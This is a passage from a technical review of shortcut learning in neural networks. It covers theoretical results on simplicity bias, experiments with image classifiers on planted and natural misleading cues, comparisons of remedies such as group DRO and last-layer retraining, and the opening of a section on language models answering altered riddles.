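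Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, were nearly unbiased in these experiments, but adding a single layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias. This is consistent with the two-feature example, because the linear model's early bias there fades as training continues, and Hermann and colleagues measured models after training. They also prove, for an approximation to very wide two-layer networks, that availability biases a nonlinear network but not a linear one.

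In a further test, each image contained a circle and a square, and their colours were the two features the network could use to predict the label. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, relied on the colour of whichever shape covered more of the image, even when the smaller shape's colour predicted the label better. Hermann and colleagues suggest that this may explain why networks often use the background of a photograph instead of the object, since grass, for example, usually covers more of a picture than the cow does.

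### What researchers have proved about early training

Real networks have many layers and millions of weights, so nobody can follow their training by hand as in the example. The available proofs cover simplified networks, but they give conditions under which a network learns a shortcut first.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse a wide two-layer network. Each training example is the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and random noise. In the first steps, the network behaves almost like a linear model. The contribution of each feature to the output grows in proportion to

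- core feature: (size)² × the share of all examples that belong to the class
- spurious feature: (size)² × (the share that belong to the class and have the cue − the share that belong to the other class and have it)

For the two-feature example, this gives 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for the core feature and 9 × (0.45 − 0.05) = 3.6 for the shortcut, the same contributions as after the first step above.

Their second theorem covers a slightly later point in training and depends on noise. The noise-to-signal ratio of a feature is the spread of the noise in it divided by the feature's size. A patch of uniform colour has a low ratio, and the shape of a handwritten digit has a higher one because people write differently. If R_s is the ratio for the shortcut and R_c the ratio for the core feature, the core feature's contribution to the output on ordinary examples is at most about

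√2 · R_s / R_c

on a scale where the labels are +1 and −1. If the shortcut's ratio is a twentieth of the core feature's, the core feature contributes at most 0.07, and the shortcut almost entirely determines the output. The theorem assumes that conflicting examples become a vanishing share of the data as the training set grows. It also describes one moment early in training, so it leaves open what the network does later.

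A condition that closely matches the two-feature example comes from Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They write β_s and β_c for the strengths of the shortcut and the core feature, and α for the share of examples in which the two agree. The shortcut is learned first if

β_s · (2α − 1) > β_c

When this condition holds, the network's expected score on conflicting examples has the wrong sign for some time after training starts. If the strengths in the two-feature example are the squared sizes, 9 and 1, the left side is 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, far above 1. The condition would still hold if the shortcut agreed with the label in only 56% of cases. A very available cue can therefore dominate the network's early predictions even when it is only slightly better than chance. Fazla and Hashemi's proof again concerns very wide networks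 that behave almost linearly. They also trained ResNet-50, a larger image network, to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and its response to the background settled much faster than its response to the bird.

In these models a feature is easy because it is large or clean. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, study features that differ in how much computation they require. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and one type of feature is a parity, the product of several entries in the list. Changing any one of those entries reverses the parity, so a network gains no accuracy by using only some of them, and each added entry makes the parity much harder to learn. In one experiment, the shortcut was a parity of 4 entries, the core feature was a parity of 10, and the two agreed in 90% of cases.

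A simpler or more reliable shortcut delayed the learning of the core feature. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed it down. Qiu and colleagues explain part of the delay with a calculation that also works for the two-feature example. Suppose that one part of the network has already learned to use the shortcut as well as the shortcut alone allows. If λ is the share of examples in which the features agree, the pull on the core feature falls to

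4λ(1 − λ)

of its original strength. At 90% agreement this is 0.36, so in the two-feature example the pull on the core weight would drop from 0.5 to 0.18. At 99% agreement it is about 0.04. The core feature still grows, but at a twenty-fifth of the speed.

In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, which supplied an endless stream of fresh examples, the network learned the core feature perfectly even at 99% agreement, but it also kept the shortcut. They write that the shortcut's contribution falls to zero in the ideal limit, but their loss formula implies that it levels off at ½ ln(λ/(1 − λ)), where λ is the agreement rate. At 90% agreement this is 1.10, about three times the final shortcut weight of 0.37 in the two-feature example.

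LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a stronger result about a similar problem, and they analyse all of training without treating the network as linear. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, a rule known as XOR, so neither input predicts the label alone. A third input is the shortcut and nearly always equals the label. The network has two layers and trains on a fresh batch of examples at each step.

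At first, the weights for both features grow exponentially at similar rates, but the shortcut starts far ahead. Once it dominates, the network fits the ordinary examples so well that they have little further effect on the weights, and the core feature's weights almost stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar show that after as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without a shortcut, its accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on conflicting ones as the number of inputs grows.

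This proof requires the share of conflicting examples to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated networks with a larger, fixed share, the shortcut's weights first rose and then fell, and part of the network learned XOR. In both papers, then, a shortcut delays learning of the core feature. Whether the delay becomes permanent depends on how many conflicting examples there are and how long training lasts.

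### Why more data can change which feature a network uses

Time is only one of the things that a core feature needs. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the choice of feature by the amount of data available. They treat learning as compression. To send somebody the labels of N examples in as few bits as possible, one can send a rule that predicts the labels, followed by corrections for whatever the rule does not predict. The total cost is

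(bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits per label, given the rule)

A simple rule has a short description but may need many corrections. When there are few examples, the rule's description makes up most of the message, so the simple rule gives the shorter message. As the number of examples grows, the corrections come to make up most of the message, and a complex but more accurate rule makes it shorter overall.

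In an invented example, the shortcut rule takes 100 bits to describe and the core rule takes 1,000. The core rule predicts every label correctly. The shortcut is right in 90% of cases, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per label. The core rule therefore gives a shorter total description of the rule and labels once there are more than 900 ÷ 0.47, or about 1,900, examples. If the shortcut is right in 99% of cases, the uncertainty falls to 0.08 bits per label and the switch comes at about 11,000 examples. If the shortcut is always right, the core rule never gives the shorter description.

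More examples from the same source can help. Examples that conflict with the shortcut remain just as rare in proportion, but their number grows, and each one adds to the shortcut's total error. However, the model may need far more data than anyone has before it stops relying on the shortcut.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on networks that classified images of handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The colour of the digit was a simple but unreliable cue. They estimated how complex each rule was from the number of examples a network needs to learn it, so "simple" here means learnable from few examples. Networks trained on small sets relied on colour, and those trained on larger sets relied on shape. Across different versions of the task, the predicted and observed points at which networks switched from colour to shape had a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden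 switch, but real networks switched gradually. The theory is also limited to rules that each use only one kind of feature.

The same theory predicts that too much data can do harm. In another version of the task, each image carried one of many small watermarks that revealed its source. Combining the watermark with the other cues predicted the label better than the digit alone, but the network had to memorise many patterns to use it. Networks relied on the digit most at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they moved to the watermark, which would fail on images from a new source. Simplicity bias delayed this shift because the watermark was more complicated to use than the digit.

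### Many models that fit equally well

If the shortcut always agrees with the label in the two-feature example, any two sets of weights with the same value of 3w_s + w_c give identical scores on each example in the training set and in an ordinary test set.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-back examples but behave differently in other settings. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes chance choices such as the starting weights. The models had nearly the same scores on ordinary tests, but their scores varied much more on tests designed to imitate changed conditions. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging and language tasks, among others.

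The two-feature example shows how a starting point can have this effect. Suppose that, with 100% agreement, one run starts with both weights at zero and another starts with a shortcut weight of −1 and a core weight of 3. Both runs initially give every training example a score of 0, and gradient descent changes their weights by identical amounts at every step. Suppose training stops when examples with y = +1 score 5.

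| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights (shortcut, core) | 0, 0 | −1, 3 |
| Final weights (shortcut, core) | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 3.5 |
| Score of an ordinary example (y = +1) | 5 | 5 |
| Score of a conflicting example (y = +1) | −4 | 2 |

The two runs have the same loss throughout but give opposite answers to the conflicting example. If training continued until ordinary examples scored more than 7.5, the second run would get the conflicting example wrong as well.

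Underspecification means that the data leave the choice of model open. Simplicity bias is a related but distinct concept: the training procedure's systematic tendency to produce simpler models. It can also affect the result when the data favour the core feature, as they do at 90% agreement, if training ends too soon.

### How far speed is to blame

Slower training does not solve the problem in the two-feature example, because the harm comes from how fast the model learns the shortcut relative to the core feature. Reducing the learning rate to 0.1 changes the first step from 1.2 and 0.5 to 0.12 and 0.05. The ratio stays the same, so the model still misclassifies the conflicting example, and it needs roughly ten times as many steps to correct the error.

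Experiments provide evidence that this relative speed matters. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) compares networks trained on a dataset where the shortcut has no link to the label with networks trained on a version where repeated copies of some examples create a link. Copying examples adds no new cases, and any rule that separated the classes before still does. Yet the networks trained on the version with copies relied more on the shortcut. In the two-feature example, the shortcut would have no pull at the start if there were equal numbers of ordinary and conflicting examples. Copying the ordinary examples until they outnumber the conflicting ones nine to one raises this initial pull to 1.2.

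However, the easiest association often loses its early lead. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments by others in which standard training learned the core feature as long as the shortcut was imperfect, although the network's answers still relied on the shortcut. Retraining only the last layer can then correct the answers. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) trained networks on coloured digits. The networks learned the colour quickly but later relied mainly on the digit's shape.

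Li and colleagues also argue that the outcome depends on how many examples the network trains on at each step. In their theory, using the whole training set favours the shortcut in the long run, while using small random batches favours the core feature. Smaller batches did reduce the bias in their experiments, but the theory assumes that separate parts of the network already specialise in each feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trains on batches and still ends up relying on the shortcut, although their proof requires large batches and covers a limited number of steps.

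Some shortcuts keep their influence for reasons unrelated to speed. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, calculate the best possible weights for a linear network trained on squared error, so the order of learning plays no part in the result. The examples form clusters, and most of them belong to clusters that share the shortcut. If the clusters point in unrelated directions, the weight on cluster k is, apart from its sign,

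π_k · m_k / (v + π_k · m_k²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, m_k is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average spread within clusters. Take two large clusters with 45% of the data each and two small ones with 5% each, all with m_k = 1. If v is 1, the large clusters get weights of 0.31 and the small ones 0.05. If v is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.98, so the imbalance almost vanishes. When examples vary a lot, even a fully trained linear model relies more on what most of them have in common. Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in small nonlinear networks and in ResNet-18.

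Longer training can also make this problem worse. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove that in two-layer networks with small starting weights, the output depends on only a few directions in the input early in training. For data with an XOR-like pattern, and under an assumption they checked by experiment, this narrowing increases late in training. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new settings, and their experiments with pairs of small images support this.

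The shortcut's early lead can be useful because it helps identify training examples that conflict with the shortcut. Yang and colleagues group examples by the network's output early in training, when the shortcut dominates, so that a second round of training can give the conflicting examples more weight. Qiu and colleagues found that methods of this type can fail when the shortcut is about as complex as the core feature, because the network then learns both at the same time and its early mistakes no longer identify the conflicting examples.

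All of this theory comes from small networks, mostly with two layers, and from data in which researchers separated the core feature from the shortcut in advance. It shows that gradient descent can prefer an easy cue to a reliable one. This is more likely when the easy cue is large, clean or simple, when few examples conflict with it, and when there is too little training or data to overcome its early lead. The theory does not establish how often these conditions occur in photographs or medical scans. If a cue agrees with the label in every training example, changing how fast the network learns it cannot provide the information needed to identify the right feature. Somebody has to add conflicting examples or specify that feature in some other way.

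## Experiments with image classifiers and misleading cues

The proofs about early learning cover small networks and artificial data. To see whether full-sized image classifiers behave the same way, researchers plant a misleading cue in the training pictures or find one already there. They train a network in the usual way and then test it on conflicting examples, where the cue points to the wrong answer.

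### Why planting a cue can establish a cause

A field study may find that a classifier does worse at a new hospital, but the scanners, patients and staff are also different there, and any of these could be responsible. In an experiment, researchers can change one cue and keep everything else the same. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights on the same birds in the same order, changing only the backgrounds. For one network the backgrounds were unrelated to the type of bird, while for the other nearly every background matched it. If the second network makes more errors on later tests, and the difference recurs when the experiment is repeated, the backgrounds caused the extra errors.

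New examples from the same source as the training data would not reveal a shortcut, so the test has to come from outside the training distribution. In their 2020 review, Geirhos and colleagues say such a test should have a clear shift in the data, a well-defined right answer, and enough difficulty that most current models struggle. A bird on an unusual background meets the second requirement, but white noise does not, because it has no right answer.

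Geirhos and colleagues also argue that such networks generalise in unintended ways, rather than simply failing to generalise, as when a network labels every green landscape "sheep".

### Two cues that are both always right

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made each training image out of two smaller ones. One half showed a handwritten 0 or 1 from the MNIST dataset. The other showed a car or a truck from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class.

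They then replaced one half of each test image with the corresponding half of a randomly chosen image. Accuracy stayed close to 100% when they shuffled the vehicles, but fell to about 50%, no better than chance, when they shuffled the digits. The networks had learned to use the digit and ignore the vehicle, although similar networks can tell cars from trucks well when the vehicle is the only cue. Averaging the answers of several networks did not solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to cause mistakes.

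The training data do not mark the vehicle as the core feature, so the networks made no mistake by the standard of their training. The experiment shows which cue they use when the data do not favour either one, but not whether they would use the easy cue if it were less reliable.

In *Shortcut Invariance*, Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025) varied how reliably a digit's colour predicted its label. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the images, so the digit's shape predicted the label in only 75% of cases. The colour agreed with the label in 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of the training images. On test images where the link between colour and label was reversed, a standard network scored 73.8%, 66.7%, 27.3% and 0% respectively.

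A low score on conflicting examples is evidence of simplicity bias only if the core feature was at least as predictive as the shortcut. The drop at 90% does not meet this condition, because colour was then the better predictor. The best possible classifier for those training data would also follow the colour whenever the two cues disagreed.

### Birds on the wrong background

Waterbirds has become a standard test of this kind. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues created it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2020) by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of land or water. About 95% of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the matching background. Of the rest, 184 show landbirds on water and only 56 show waterbirds on land.

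The researchers started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. After standard training on Waterbirds, it correctly classified 97.3% of images in a mix like the training set, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst.

That figure is now mainly of historical interest, and later ones vary widely. Pal and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 72.6% for a standard pretrained network. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, report 32.2% for networks trained from scratch. The studies also differ in other settings, but pretraining on a broad range of photographs seems to help a lot, perhaps because the network then already has good features for recognising birds.

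Tsoy and Konstantinov give a cleaner comparison of older and newer designs. All their networks were pretrained on ImageNet. They used photographs of celebrities as well as birds. For the celebrities, the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was gender. Their two levels of skew imply that roughly 3% or 0.4% of the training images conflicted with the cue. In the test images, the cue had no link to the label. The table gives error rates in per cent.

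| Network | Birds: no skew | 3% conflicting | 0.4% conflicting | Hair: no skew | 3% conflicting | 0.4% conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (2015) | 2.5 | 10.7 | 25.3 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 21.3 |
| ResNet-18 (2016) | 2.1 | 8.5 | 18.2 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 19.4 |
| DeiT-Ti (2021) | 2.0 | 9.4 | 19.9 | 5.8 | 11.3 | 20.4 |
| ConvNeXt-T (2022) | 0.8 | 3.7 | 10.9 | 5.8 | 11.4 | 20.8 |

The newest design made the fewest errors on birds, though the skew still multiplied its error rate by about fourteen. It did no better than the others on hair colour, so progress on one shortcut is weak evidence of progress on another.

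The visibility of a cue also matters. Tsoy and Konstantinov blended a small digit into the corner of each photograph as a watermark that usually indicated the class. With few conflicting images, a faint watermark raised ResNet-18's error from 4.1% to 11.3%, while a bold one raised it from 4.3% to 25.3%. The two watermarks were equally reliable, so the difference comes from what Hermann and colleagues call availability.

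### Animals photographed in new places

Pasted birds look artificial and don't occur in practice. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery et al., 2018) used photographs from camera traps, cameras in the wild that take a picture when something moves. A fixed camera photographs the same background repeatedly, so the background can become a cue to the species that usually visit. The researchers trained a network on images from some locations and tested it on new images from both those locations and others.

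The network named the wrong species in about 19% of test images from familiar locations and 41% of those from new ones. When the researchers cropped each image to the animal, the errors fell to about 8% and 20%. Removing most of the background therefore helped in both cases, but the error rate was still more than twice as high in new locations. Some of the difficulty must come from the cropped image itself, for example from the lighting, the camera angle or the background that remains around the animal. The study shows that changing location increases errors, but it can't separate these causes as clearly as an experiment with a planted cue could.

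Later models do better at new locations. WILDS, a collection of datasets by Koh and colleagues, includes a larger camera-trap task, scored by an average that gives rare and common species equal weight. A ResNet-50 scored about 47 out of 100 at familiar locations and 31 at new ones. In *Finetune like You Pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) reached about 60 and 46 with a much larger network pretrained on pictures and captions from the web. The larger network scored roughly as well at new locations as the ResNet-50 did at familiar ones, but the gap between familiar and new locations hardly narrowed.

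### Where in the network the shortcut sits

An image network processes a picture in layers. The early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, and the last layer assigns the picture to a class. If one layer were responsible for a shortcut, engineers could fix the shortcut in that layer.

To test this, Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each network into six blocks and trained some blocks on skewed data and the rest on clean data. This lets them ask two questions about any block:

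- How much of the extra error disappears if the block learns from clean data while the others learn from skewed data? They call this the block's share of "spurious feature encoding".
- How much of the extra error remains if the block learns from skewed data while the others learn from clean data? They call this its share of "core feature forgetting".

No single block accounted for all of the extra error on either measure. In a cumulative analysis starting from the input, encoding built up in the earlier and middle blocks, and forgetting occurred mostly at the end. This suggests that the network first picks up the shortcut and then, because the shortcut predicts so well, loses information about the core feature before producing its answer.

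For ResNet-18 on the birds, with few conflicting images, the skew adds 16.1 percentage points of error. About a third of that, 5.4 points, remains if only the last layer learns from clean data, and practically none remains if every layer except the last does. A last layer trained on skewed data therefore does little harm when it receives good features, and most of the added error appears only when the last layer and the layers before it all learn from skewed data.

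The pattern also varied with the dataset and the network. The watermark entered early and the gender cue in later blocks, presumably because gender is harder to recognise. Tsoy and Konstantinov conclude that repairs aimed at particular layers would have to be designed for each dataset and architecture.

### Right outline, wrong name

A classifier gives one label for a whole picture, so its mistakes do not show whether it failed to find the object or found it and misnamed it. Segmentation models label every pixel, which makes it possible to distinguish these two errors. In *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026) trained such models to outline and name landbirds and waterbirds, using two training sets of the same size. Bird type and background were unrelated in one set and matched in 95% of images in the other.

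For a model built on ResNet-50, the share of bird pixels labelled correctly fell from 91.6% to 83.4% when the background became a cue. Most of the loss came from pixels assigned to the wrong kind of bird, whose share rose from 5.7% to 12.6%. The share mistaken for background rose only from 2.6% to 4.0%. A second model, built on a newer type of network, changed in the same way but by less.

Achara and colleagues repeated the experiment with real photographs of cats and dogs, using the indoor or outdoor setting as the cue. They had to do little to introduce this cue, since 71% of the usable cat pictures in the source collection were clearly indoors and 88% of the dog pictures were clearly outdoors. Some models outlined an indoor dog correctly but labelled it "cat". The camera-trap study had similarly found that locating animals carried over to new places better than naming them did.

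Achara and colleagues scored each image by how evenly the model divided its probability between the two kinds of animal. The mislabelled pixels were concentrated in the tenth of images with the highest scores, so a system could decline to answer for those images, much as in Bishop's reject option. However, when the cue was strong in training, mislabelling also appeared in images with lower scores, and this rule would miss those errors.

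### Remedies as tests of the explanation

According to Geirhos and colleagues, the rule a network learns depends on its architecture, training data, loss function and optimisation method. A remedy that changes one of these can also test an explanation of why the network relies on a shortcut, because the change should reduce that reliance if the explanation is right.

Rebalancing the groups makes all combinations of background and label equally common in the training data. This should help if a network relies on the background because the two agree too often. The segmentation experiment is a direct test, because its two training sets were the same size. Balancing more than halved the mislabelled pixels in the ResNet-50 model. However, someone has to know the cue, label it in every image, and either find more conflicting images or discard ordinary ones. If 98% of 800 training images agree with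 the cue and each kind of conflicting image occurs 8 times, discarding images until the groups are equal leaves only 32.

Some methods try to avoid cue labels. Just Train Twice trains one network, treats the images it misclassifies as probable conflicting examples, and gives them more weight when training a second. Pal and colleagues list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with pretrained networks as 86.7%, against 72.6% for standard training, though its average accuracy is lower, at 93.3% against 97.3%. Li and colleagues found almost no gain, 32.9% against 32.2%, when they trained from scratch and chose the settings without looking at worst-group accuracy. A method that trains without cue labels can therefore still depend on them for tuning.

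Group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues, trains for worst-group accuracy by giving more weight in the loss function to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. It needs a group label for every training image. With ordinary settings, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% with standard training to 76.9%. Both methods had reached 100% accuracy on the training images in every group, which left little loss to reweight. When the researchers penalised large network weights much more heavily, which prevents a network from memorising individual images, group DRO reached 84.6% and standard training fell to 21.3%.

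In the two-feature example in the previous section, the model could fit the conflicting examples only by using the core feature. A large network can also memorise them, and training then no longer pushes it to learn the core feature. Changing the loss function therefore helps most when something also stops the network from memorising.

Changing the loss helped less with segmentation. In experiments by Achara and colleagues, group DRO reduced the share of mislabelled pixels from 12.6% to 11.7% in one model but increased it from 10.0% to 11.5% in the other.

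Retraining only the last layer tests whether a network has learned the core feature at all. Engineers keep the earlier layers unchanged and retrain the last one on a small set with equal numbers of images from each group. This cannot work if the earlier layers don't carry the core feature. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds this way. The method takes little compute, and only the small balanced set needs group labels, but that set should consist of images the network has not trained on.

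The success of this method implies that the pretrained network had learned to recognise birds but gave the background too much weight. The experiments with separate blocks partly support this. When there were few conflicting images, training the last layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the extra error, depending on the dataset and network. The rest came from what the earlier layers had lost.

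### Modelling the whole image

Generative classifiers change what the network has to learn. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each class given the image, p(y|x), and a shortcut can be almost enough for that. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the probability of the image given the class, and finds the class by Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) · p(y)

It has to account for the bird as well as the background, so it cannot stop at the shortcut.

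A simple generative classifier shows how this can help. If each feature has a bell-shaped distribution within each class, and the features vary independently there, the weight of a feature is

(difference between its class averages) / (its variance within a class)

In the two-feature example, the shortcut had size 3 and agreed with the label in 90% of cases. Its class averages are +2.4 and −2.4 and its variance within a class is 3.24, so its weight is 4.8/3.24 ≈ 1.5. If the core feature has a little noise, with a variance of 0.1, its weight is 2/0.1 = 20. A conflicting example with y = +1 then scores about 20 − 3 × 1.5 = 15.5, which is correct. The shortcut's occasional failures increase its variance, which reduces its weight from the start.

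Li and colleagues classified images with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. They added noise to each image, had the model remove it given each possible class in turn, and chose the class with the smallest error. They classified text with a language model that starts from a class label and predicts the words that follow. They trained all the models from scratch, without group labels. The figures are percentage accuracies for the worst group or for new settings, depending on the dataset.

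| Task | Standard training | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| Blond hair, with gender as the cue | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Tumour tissue from a new hospital | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Land use in later satellite images, worst region | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| Toxic online comments | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The gains are large, but they may not all come from relying less on the shortcut. On Waterbirds, accuracy on ordinary test images also rose, from 88.8% to 96.8%, and the worst group improved by about as much as that rise would predict, so the generative classifier may simply have been better overall. On hair colour and toxic comments, it did better on the worst group than its ordinary accuracy would predict, which is stronger evidence that it relied less on the shortcut. It also used a different kind of network from the classifiers it was compared with, so the objective was not the only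 difference between them.

Training took two to three days on a single graphics processor. Classification is slower than with an ordinary network because the diffusion model has to process every image many times for each class. On the comments, accuracy over all ordinary test cases fell from 90.6% to 79.8%. Pretrained networks with other remedies still do better on some of these tasks. For example, Just Train Twice reaches 86.7% on Waterbirds.

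### Training data without conflicting examples

Most of these remedies find the conflicting examples and make them count for more. When there are none, group DRO has no loss to weight for the missing groups, and there is no balanced set for retraining the last layer. Just Train Twice uses a first network's mistakes to find these examples, but a network that uses a perfect shortcut makes no mistakes on its training images.

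When a shortcut always agrees with the label, reweighting the examples can't help, because models that rely on different features can fit every example equally well, as in the two-feature example. A generative classifier would also fail. If the shortcut of size 3 always agreed with the label and had the same variance as the core feature, 0.1, its weight would be 60 and the core feature's would be 20, so the classifier would get every conflicting example wrong.

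Pal and colleagues tested standard training, Just Train Twice and a related method called Learning from Failure on the coloured digits with a perfect cue. All three scored 0% when the colours were reversed. When they removed every conflicting image from the Waterbirds training set and trained without pretrained features, the methods reached worst-group accuracies of 23.9%, 18.8% and 22.2% respectively.

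Pal and colleagues' own method instead assumes that the shortcut is more strongly correlated with the label than any single part of the core feature. It compresses each image into a short list of numbers, measures how strongly each number is correlated with the label, and adds the most noise to those with the strongest correlation, so the classifier has to rely on the others. If the core feature had the strongest correlation, the method would add the most noise to that feature instead of the shortcut. The method scored 70.3% on the reversed digits, where the deliberate mislabelling helps to make the assumption true. It reached 58.9% in the worst group on hair colour, against 27.5% for standard training, but only 31.0% on Waterbirds. Pal and colleagues attribute the weak result on Waterbirds to the difficulty of isolating a whole background in a few numbers.

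Another idea is to make the network learn more of the features that predict the answer. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, reports that this overcomes spurious correlations in simple settings, without special assumptions about the task, loss or architecture. A network must learn the core feature before it can use it, but something still has to determine which learned features should count when they disagree.

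### Which gains hold up

Researchers usually report results for their own methods under favourable conditions, often with hundreds of training examples in which the misleading cue conflicts with the label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared several remedies under harder conditions. Most tasks had 800 images for training and 200 for choosing the settings. In the symmetric version of each task, the cue agreed with the label in 98% of images, which left 8 training images in each group where the two conflicted.

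Their simplest task was to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, with the brightness of the background as the cue. After standard training, the network classified every training image correctly, including the 16 conflicting ones, but its worst-group accuracy on new images was 1.8%. It had memorised the conflicting images without learning to use the brightness of the square.

Delzer and Bender then tried to correct the same trained networks with each remedy. The table shows the average accuracy over the four groups. A network that relies entirely on the cue would score about 50%. The first four rows are the symmetric versions. The last row is a small medical dataset whose cue arose naturally, with at least 93 training images in every group.

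| Task and cue | Uncorrected | Last layer retrained | Group DRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background | 51.1 | 52.1 | 61.3 | 94.5 |
| Smiling; watermark | 51.3 | 57.5 | 56.3 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair; gender | 72.7 | 73.1 | 73.0 | 79.1 |
| Tumour tissue; colour tint of each hospital | 55.3 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.7 |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles; size | 72.5 | 82.7 | 79.2 | 83.9 |

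Retraining the last layer achieved little with 32 images, but much more on the follicles, with 372. This is compatible with the earlier successes, but suggests that they depended on plenty of conflicting examples and on pretrained features, which these networks lacked. The comparison also put two of the methods at a disadvantage. The images for retraining the last layer came from the original training set, and the researchers applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, although it is normally used from the start of training.

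The best results came from counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD). An image generator changes each picture just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher then judges whether the true class has changed. If it has not, the altered picture joins the training set with its original label. This creates examples in which the cue and the class conflict, so the method can work even when the training data contain none. CFKD needs no group labels, but it used the most resources of any method in the comparison and requires a teacher that is not misled by the cue. Here the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which someone with only the skewed data would not have. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent replication would be valuable.

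Even CFKD failed on a second version of the tumour task, where only one group was rare. It left accuracy at 75.4%, while retraining the last layer raised it to 81.8%. Two other methods look for the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to the cue. One removes that direction, and the other penalises the network for responding to it. The penalty method was second best overall, but it also failed on this task.

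Most of the methods require information about which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain this information automatically by grouping images according to the regions that had influenced the network. For four of the nine datasets, the groups were too poor to use. Choosing the settings was also difficult, because the set reserved for this purpose held only two images from each rare group. Accuracy on such a group could only be measured as 0%, 50% or 100%, so a version of a model can look best by chance.

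### What planted cues leave out

A planted cue is usually a single property with two values, such as land or water, and researchers know about it in advance. Ordinary photographs contain many cues, which vary by degrees and overlap. Two classes and one planted cue give four groups to balance, but ten such cues give 2,048, most of which would be empty in any dataset of ordinary size.

The cues in these experiments are also unusually strong and clean. Delzer and Bender's networks relied almost completely on a watermark or the brightness of the background, but less on gender, which a network has to infer from many smaller details. The size of the effect therefore depends on which cue the researcher plants, so it can't be used to estimate how badly classifiers do on ordinary images.

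Remedies can also look better on planted cues than on natural ones. On tumour images from hospitals not seen in training, the noise method of Pal and colleagues scored 83.3% and standard training 81.6%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of their method. Hospitals differ in tissue staining and scanner calibration, among other things, and the method had no list of these differences. On the coloured digits, which had a single, easily isolated cue, the same method raised accuracy from 0% to 70.3%.

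## Experiments with language models

The image classifiers in the previous section mostly chose among a few fixed classes after training on a limited set of pictures. A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it, using an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Its developers then train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers. Models that also accept images are called vision-language models.

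Such broad training makes wholly new inputs rarer, since people have written about cows on beaches and most other things a user might ask about. But a request can closely resemble a very common text and differ in one detail that changes the answer. Such a request is a conflicting example, because its familiar form is a shortcut to the stock answer while its content requires a different one.

Outside researchers can't add a cue to a commercial model's training data, and they usually don't know what the data contain. Most of the experiments therefore start with something that almost certainly appeared many times in the training data, such as a famous riddle or a picture of a dog, and change one detail. In two of the studies, the researchers also trained their own models, which let them control the association directly.

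### Altered puzzles and medical cases

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday and leaves three days later, also on Friday. The solution is that Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to solve, because three days after Friday is Monday. They made 30 such pairs of original and altered riddles and asked nine models each question ten times. The models, all from the first half of 2026, included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also had 100 adults each answer three genuine riddles and three altered ones.

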